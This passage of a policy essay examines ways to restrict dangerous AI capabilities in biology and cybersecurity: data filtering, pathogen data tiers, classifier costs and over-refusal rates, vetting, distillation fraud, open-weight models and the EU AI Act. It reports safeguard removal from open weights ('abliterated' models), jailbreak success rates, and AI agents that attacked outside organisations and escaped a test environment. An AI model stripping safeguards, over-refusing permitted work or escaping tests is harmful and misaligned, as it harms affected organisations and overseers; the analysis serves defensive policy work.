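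The removal is only partial. In a simpler test using children's stories, GRAM still scored 0.61 on one topic whose module was off, and data filtering scored 0.65, probably because predicting any story relies heavily on general knowledge of language. In tests of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly as the models grew. However, the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and both are far smaller than frontier models. They measured text prediction, which doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a virus or break into a network.

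Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method. That is probably a bigger problem for cybersecurity than for virology, since finding a flaw in a program requires much the same knowledge as writing the program. They also don't know how the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant would affect the separation. A law requiring such modules would be premature, but the results justify testing them on a much larger model.

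### Restricting the data

Governments could restrict access to viral data if models trained without it are worse at virology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from two biological models, ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes. Both performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. But when other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. A developer who excludes viral data therefore achieves little if anyone can download that data and fine-tune the model on it.

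Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* that February, propose limiting public access to what they call a "narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", a phrase Newsmax quotes. The companion paper with Berke sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
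| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | What lets viruses spread between species or escape detection, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced properties | Screening in advance |

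At the top two levels, scientists would use a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already does this with health records. Training a large AI model this way would take a lot of secure computing power, so the companion paper recommends that Congress fund a shared facility that small laboratories could afford.

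An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and a right of appeal, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to decide on requests for genetic data. The board would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, and would need to do so within days because open data are most useful while a new virus is spreading.

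The proposal would not restrict existing data, and it would need other countries with major laboratories to adopt similar rules. It also assumes that the most dangerous capabilities require experimental data on what each mutation does. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will replicate and spread, so restricting the experimental data would help less. The case for restricting data is strongest for levels 3 and 4, where new data usually require costly laboratory work, and weakest for level 1, since many viral sequences are already public.

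Someone still has to decide which datasets belong at each level. Jassi Pannu, who worked on both papers, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on this, so some developers make their best guess about what to leave out. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves, with guidance on which users count as legitimate and how to verify them.

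### What the filters cost

Classifiers are already in use, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on their drawbacks. In the company's tests, the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

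The newer version uses less computing power because it works in two stages. A simple probe checks the model's internal calculations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all the dangerous questions they were asking.

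Most of the fall in wrongful refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% seems to have come from something other than the two-stage design, perhaps from where Anthropic set the threshold for a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for comparison, and this version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system does save a lot of computation, needing only 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one. Other safeguards are still expensive. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's external work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, and describes the computing cost as significant.

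An average over all users is also a poor measure of the effect on biologists. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in tests. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development, although it had by then enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists.

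Ordinary drug development can look as suspicious as vaccine work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

*BioFirewall* reports a separate test in which Claude models differed widely in how often they declined to engage when asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and 76.4%. Opus 4.8 was almost as cautious about toxins as Sonnet 5, with less than a fifth as many wrongful refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined no sequences of either kind. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, but they suggest that developers can still refuse legitimate researchers much less often without giving up much caution.

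Programmers have had similar problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a cyber classifier it later added to Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, it said that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. Part of that drop came from a change of policy rather than better classification, because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Being able to look for flaws might be enough for the water utility's engineer.

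The restrictions also affect independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Kelly, writing on a company blog, gives Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark as 55.8%, compared with 60.9% under the looser safeguards for approved users. A law that relies on outside evaluators would need to give them that looser access, or they would be testing the filter along with the model.

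When people asked Fable 5 for help developing advanced AI models, Anthropic's safeguards initially limited the model without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, the company apologised and made these safeguards visible. Willison quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That is an advantage, but researchers may rely on an answer without knowing that a safeguard has weakened it.

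### Few attackers among many users

Even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent people if very few users are malicious. Suppose that a model has 100 million users, 100 of whom are malicious, and that a filter flags 95% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the others. It catches 95 malicious users but also flags about 100,000 innocent ones, so a flagged user has only about a one in a thousand chance of being malicious. If the filter flagged only 0.01% of innocent users, it would still flag about 10,000 of them.

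How much this matters depends on what happens next. Giving 100,000 people an answer from a slightly weaker model does little harm, but closing their accounts or reporting them to the police would be indefensible. A developer that wants to do anything drastic needs more evidence, which it could get in several ways:

| What the developer does after the first flag | Innocent users still under suspicion | Malicious users still under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is malicious |
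|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Vetting: checks credentials, which clears 90% of innocent users and 5% of malicious ones | 10,000 | 90 | 1 in 110 |
| Staged review: runs a second test, which clears 99% of innocent users and 10% of malicious ones | 1,000 | 86 | 1 in 13 |
| Account history: waits a month and clears anyone the filter doesn't flag again | 100 | 90 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

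Staged review leaves few enough cases for people to read them all. But the figures in the table assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same vaccine research, the second will clear far fewer innocent users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and their separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

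The result for account history is much too optimistic because it depends on every innocent user having the same small chance of a false alarm each month, and a virologist asks about viruses all the time. Account history can clear someone who asked a single odd question, but it will make the virologist look more suspicious each month. Vetting helps with users like the virologist because they can usually prove where they work. A developer would therefore do well to use both account history and vetting.

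Vetting is also more useful if it comes before filtering. If only 50,000 approved researchers had access to a capability, the same filter would flag about 50 innocent people, although the number would probably be higher because researchers would ask more sensitive questions. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That is 17 times the share that Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse, but most of those users would need to verify themselves only once.

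### False accounts and copied models

Vetting and account history both fail if a banned user can return under another name. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers to copy Claude this way, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

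Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that spread requests across many accounts and several cloud platforms, and replaced accounts that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

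These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor that also used them to argue for stricter chip controls. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time of publication. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is also unclear. But according to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

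Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. Each request looked ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts formed a noticeable pattern. This kind of detection works well against copying because copying takes many requests. A person planning an attack might need only a few dozen answers, which would leave no such pattern.

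The fraudulent accounts also show that developers can't rely on cheap identity checks to stop a well-funded organisation. At less than $2 each, checking 24,000 people would cost under $50,000, so the checks would be an obstacle only if identities were hard to fake. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. Security researchers are among the people most likely to need restricted capabilities, so an attacker who passed a weak check by posing as one could get more access than an ordinary account allows.

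No one has published a similar count of fraud among people with vetted access to the strongest models. An accredited institution is harder to impersonate than an ordinary customer, but an approved user can still share an account or have a password stolen. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring accounts after it grants access.

### Privacy and exclusion

Monitoring approved users requires keeping records about them. Wybitul acknowledges that linking people's identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. The records could reveal a company's unrepaired security flaws or a scientist's unpublished ideas. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test questions as a result. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change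 AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility have become "adjacent concepts".

Wybitul replies that developers should publish clear privacy policies and use tools designed to analyse records while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic plans to go further by letting business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining anything. This answers many companies' objections, but a developer that keeps no records can't examine an account's history. Zero retention therefore seems reasonable mainly for organisations the developer has vetted carefully.

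Some monitoring doesn't require reading what people write. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues suggest looking for sudden large downloads or logins from unexpected countries. For their upper levels, they also propose facial recognition and checks on how each person types, which would need months of recorded behaviour. Such intrusive measures may be acceptable for the few scientists who work with enhanced pandemic viruses, but they would be disproportionate for the general public.

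Credential requirements can also exclude honest people. Biosafety certificates don't exist in the same form everywhere, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. The *Science* proposal likewise asks governments to ensure that scientists in poorer countries and institutions can still take part. Such remedies are harder to apply when a whole region is banned. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its ban on customers in China kept out scientists who obeyed the rules, while companies that could pay resellers got around it.

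## Open-weight models and how long a restriction lasts

Identity checks, filters and logs work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private computer, where the developer can't see requests or close accounts. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A restriction on a hosted model therefore becomes much less effective once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, perhaps in a country where the restriction doesn't apply.

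How long a restriction lasts depends on which ability it covers. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it was weaker than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks.

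### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in hacking in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, gives a more recent figure for hacking.

| What the researchers compared | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
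|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available on each day | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's first estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. When they required a higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

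Both versions may understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although part of the difference may be due to outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch AI also had to leave out closed developers' unreleased models.

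AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require a specialist with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. It got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

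AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure suggests it may not be, and its estimate of the general lag had grown from three months to four. These measures are too different to establish a trend.

How far open models lag in the most worrying ability is also uncertain. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models released before Mythos Preview, which brought an unusually sharp improvement in hacking ability, and it warns that the results don't predict when open models will make the same jump. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly weaker than the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was nevertheless better than GLM-5.2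 and that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

A month later Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its broader measure. A regulator that relied on a single benchmark could wrongly conclude that a restriction had become pointless.

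None of these lags accounts for price. A long run on AISI's network range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheaper, weaker model can afford many more attempts.

### RAND's tests of safeguards

The lag would matter less if safeguards stayed in place after a model's weights were published. In a 2026 study of biosecurity risks, Steph Guerra and colleagues at RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Guerra described the results in an interview without naming the models or giving scores, so the comparison is less precise than AISI's. The clearer finding was that safeguards were easy and cheap to remove, and Guerra thinks many capable people could do it.

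An attacker may not have to remove a model's restrictions themselves, because altered models are already shared online. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

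An access rule on a hosted model may therefore no longer stop a determined person from getting comparable answers, but Guerra points out that the physical obstacles to a biological attack remain.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Mozilla used early access to a restricted model to fix security bugs in its Firefox browser. Anthropic reported that in early 2026 Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The model did not necessarily find them all. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was still well behind the best closed models in late July, so anyone attacking Firefox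 with an open-weight model probably had weaker tools than Mozilla for at least three months.

Repairing a flaw protects users only once they install the repaired version. Mozilla publishes its fixes before it ships them, and a published fix reveals where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic explains that turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce expertise in reverse engineering, which slowed attackers down. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn thinks finding and repairing flaws is now fast, and deploying the repairs is the hard part.

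A few months may therefore be enough for a browser that updates itself and has a large security team, but they are much less useful to a water utility with one IT employee, whose controllers may run for years without an update. A government that restricts a hacking capability to give defenders time should also help the slowest defenders install security updates, or much of that time will be wasted.

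A flaw in Firefox is useless to an attacker once users have installed the fix, but a method for making a virus more dangerous works for as long as people are vulnerable to that virus. Vaccines, better ventilation and improved screening by DNA suppliers can reduce the danger, but these measures usually take years. Given how long the US government has taken just to replace its framework on DNA screening, a delay of four to seven months would probably achieve little.

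For biology, then, preventing the publication of a dangerous model matters more than delaying public access to a hosted one. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, there is still time to set limits on what developers publish. She worries most about open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, because pharmaceutical companies already keep much of theirs private.

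### Limits on release

Most developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe to publish. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss and trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The paper calls for shared standards with clear thresholds for open release.

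The existing tests are a poor basis for such standards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed requirements for evaluation, and most met none. A law that restricted the release of models above a capability level would have to require tests like OpenAI's, since a model that refuses harmful requests as released may be dangerous after someone alters it.

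Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3, giving the model to vetted security partners first and publishing the weights after two weeks of evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent problems, but probably not to get the fixes to most users.

In December 2026 DeepSeek published a more systematic policy, which Inc. Russia describes. It assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control, and assigns one of three levels:

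- L1 models are weaker than the best open models in the relevant field, and DeepSeek can publish them after routine checks.
- L2 models match or surpass the best open models but are weaker than the best closed ones. They need further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or surpass the best closed models in at least one dangerous field. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights; otherwise it may delay the release, limit some abilities or offer only hosted access.

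A weakness of the policy is that its levels depend on what competitors have released. If closed models become better at designing pathogens, a dangerous DeepSeek model could fall from L3 to L2 even though its own abilities haven't changed. If another company then published a stronger model, the DeepSeek model could fall to L1. A relative standard makes sense for judging how much harm one more release would add, but it can let every company follow the least careful one. A legal limit should instead be based on what the model can do, and for biology it probably shouldn't loosen when competitors improve.

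### Hosting sites and rented computers

Governments could also place duties on sites that host models. A site might have to see test results before listing a powerful model, remove versions without safeguards, or give certain files only to verified users. Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. It couldn't examine each one closely, but it could concentrate on the few most powerful models and their altered copies.

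Duties on hosts would mainly stop casual users. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually removed it, but copies still circulate widely. Such duties would work better before a model is first published than after people have copied it.

Cloud companies are another possible checkpoint. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, a model that large needs more than a terabyte of memory, so most small groups would have to rent the hardware, and the cloud company could at least check who they were. This advantage is temporary too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

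### Making open models less dangerous

A developer can publish a model's weights but try to remove its dangerous abilities first. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

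Filtering training data probably suits virology better than hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Even in virology, users who find the excluded data can train the model on it, as happened with Evo 2.

Tamper resistance is meant to prevent that kind of retraining. Researchers train the model so that its safeguards survive attempts to alter them, and they judge success by how much further training it takes to restore the dangerous ability. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* concludes that the methods are improving but the barriers are still very low. It adds that a capable AI agent could do much of the engineering needed to get around them. Guerra doubts whether anyone will ever achieve full tamper resistance.

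A government could instead accept open release and spend more on defence. It would then not have to police downloads. Britain's NCSC already recommends stronger basic security and AI-assisted defences. Spending on defence is a sensible policy for many cyber risks, provided the money reaches poorly protected organisations. Relying on defence alone is much riskier for pandemic pathogens, where one failure could kill millions of people.

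### The case for keeping weights open

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find flaws and prepare for attackers who use AI. CBS News reports that Hugging Face had used open-weight models that month to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards on closed Claude models blocked its investigators' work, which resembled an attack.

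Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that such benefits to defenders are overstated. He told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both sides have a point, and the Hugging Face case also supports giving verified defenders better access to closed models. But guaranteeing that access in an emergency would be harder than keeping a model already installed on one's own computers.

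Cost is another reason to keep models open. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models may move the risk somewhere less visible. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model is often the only way to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. If governments cut off access to these models, he expects people to turn to informal channels or suppliers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had proof that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He adds that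 customers can undo a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them train it further.

He would rather let weights circulate but build checks into the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips could then record large training runs or limit unverified work.

Gomes shows that people evade bans, but his evidence comes from bans on chips and everyday office tools. A ban on publishing a few dangerous capabilities would affect far fewer people and give them less reason to evade it. The comparison with closed models is also incomplete, because a developer that offers further training can inspect the customer's data and close the account. His own remedy would take years because, as he recognises, it has to deal with chips already in use. He is more persuasive on countries that can't train their own models, but most of their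 needs don't require a model that can take over a company's network. His argument gives good reason to reject a general ban on open weights, but much less reason to reject a narrow limit.

Little evidence exists so far on how much harm criminals do with open-weight models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. This may be partly because developers of closed models can see and report misuse on their own systems, while a criminal running a downloaded model leaves its developer no record of the misuse.

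### How current rules treat open models

The EU AI Act partly exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design and use. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation required of other developers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

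The compute threshold for presuming such risk may miss strong open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and DeepSeek trained V3.2 with 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, both below the Act's 10<sup>25</sup>. Regulators can designate smaller models individually, but they have to recognise the danger first. Gomes also points out that someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes so little computation that it falls below any likely threshold.

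In July 2024, a US federal agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them (The Decoder, *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*). The voluntary federal review of 2026 exempts open-source models altogether, according to The Blaze (2026), citing Axios. If so, the government may examine a hosted model, which its developer could still restrict or withdraw, but not an open-source model, whose release is permanent. A mandatory limit on publishing weights might also face a First Amendment challenge, as the encryption controls did.

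China's policy may have more effect on how long American restrictions last, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on the world to encourage open-source AI. By October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and "world-leading" language models could face limits on deployment abroad. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If China adopts and enforces the ban, foreign attackers may have to wait longer for an open equivalent of the best closed models. But the proposal is still a draft, and the models that Chinese companies have already published will remain available.

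## General AI laws and their record so far

A general law must define AI, or the large part of it that the law covers, whereas access controls require a list of dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act defines its scope by a system's purpose and the amount of computation used to train it, while American laws on advanced models use training computation and the developer's revenue or spending. Many of the duties in these laws are very new, and some have not yet taken effect.

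### How the EU AI Act sorts AI

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion, so the definition includes a spam filter that learned from examples but not a payroll program that only applies rules its programmers wrote. The definition covers a vast range of software, although most of it carries few or no duties because the Act then sorts systems by use.

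The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses are the next tier. Some involve products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and the running of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system complies before selling it. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

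These classes fit dual-use capabilities poorly. The Act classifies an AI system that keeps a town's water supply within safe limits as high-risk, but not a model that finds flaws in the water utility's software, whoever uses it. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are partially exempt. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against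 theft.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, number of users and other evidence.

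### The first months of EU enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

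The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, so companies had not all complied with even the simplest part of the law without prompting.

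In October the office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents were still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

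That reading makes practical sense, since the exemption's drafters presumably assumed that a model being tested would stay within the test. But the text supports it only weakly, and a court may not accept it. The question matters more than any single fine because developers can do great damage with models they haven't released.

Requests like these come before formal proceedings, and it is too early to tell whether they make models safer. The Commission also cannot yet fully check the answers. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is still building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself instead of relying on what developers tell it.

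Meanwhile, the older half of the law has been delayed. Its high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had asked for more time largely because the technical standards setting out how companies can comply were late. The EU can now question OpenAI about a model that escaped from a test, but it can't yet enforce the Act's high-risk duties against a company whose recruitment software discriminates. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law still apply to that company.

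### Working out a compute threshold

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the EU's line, using a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token in the training text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens, or 11% more text, would put it over the threshold.

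Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give a figure more than nine times the threshold.

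The formula was a fairly good guide to ability when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, but other methods now contribute much more.

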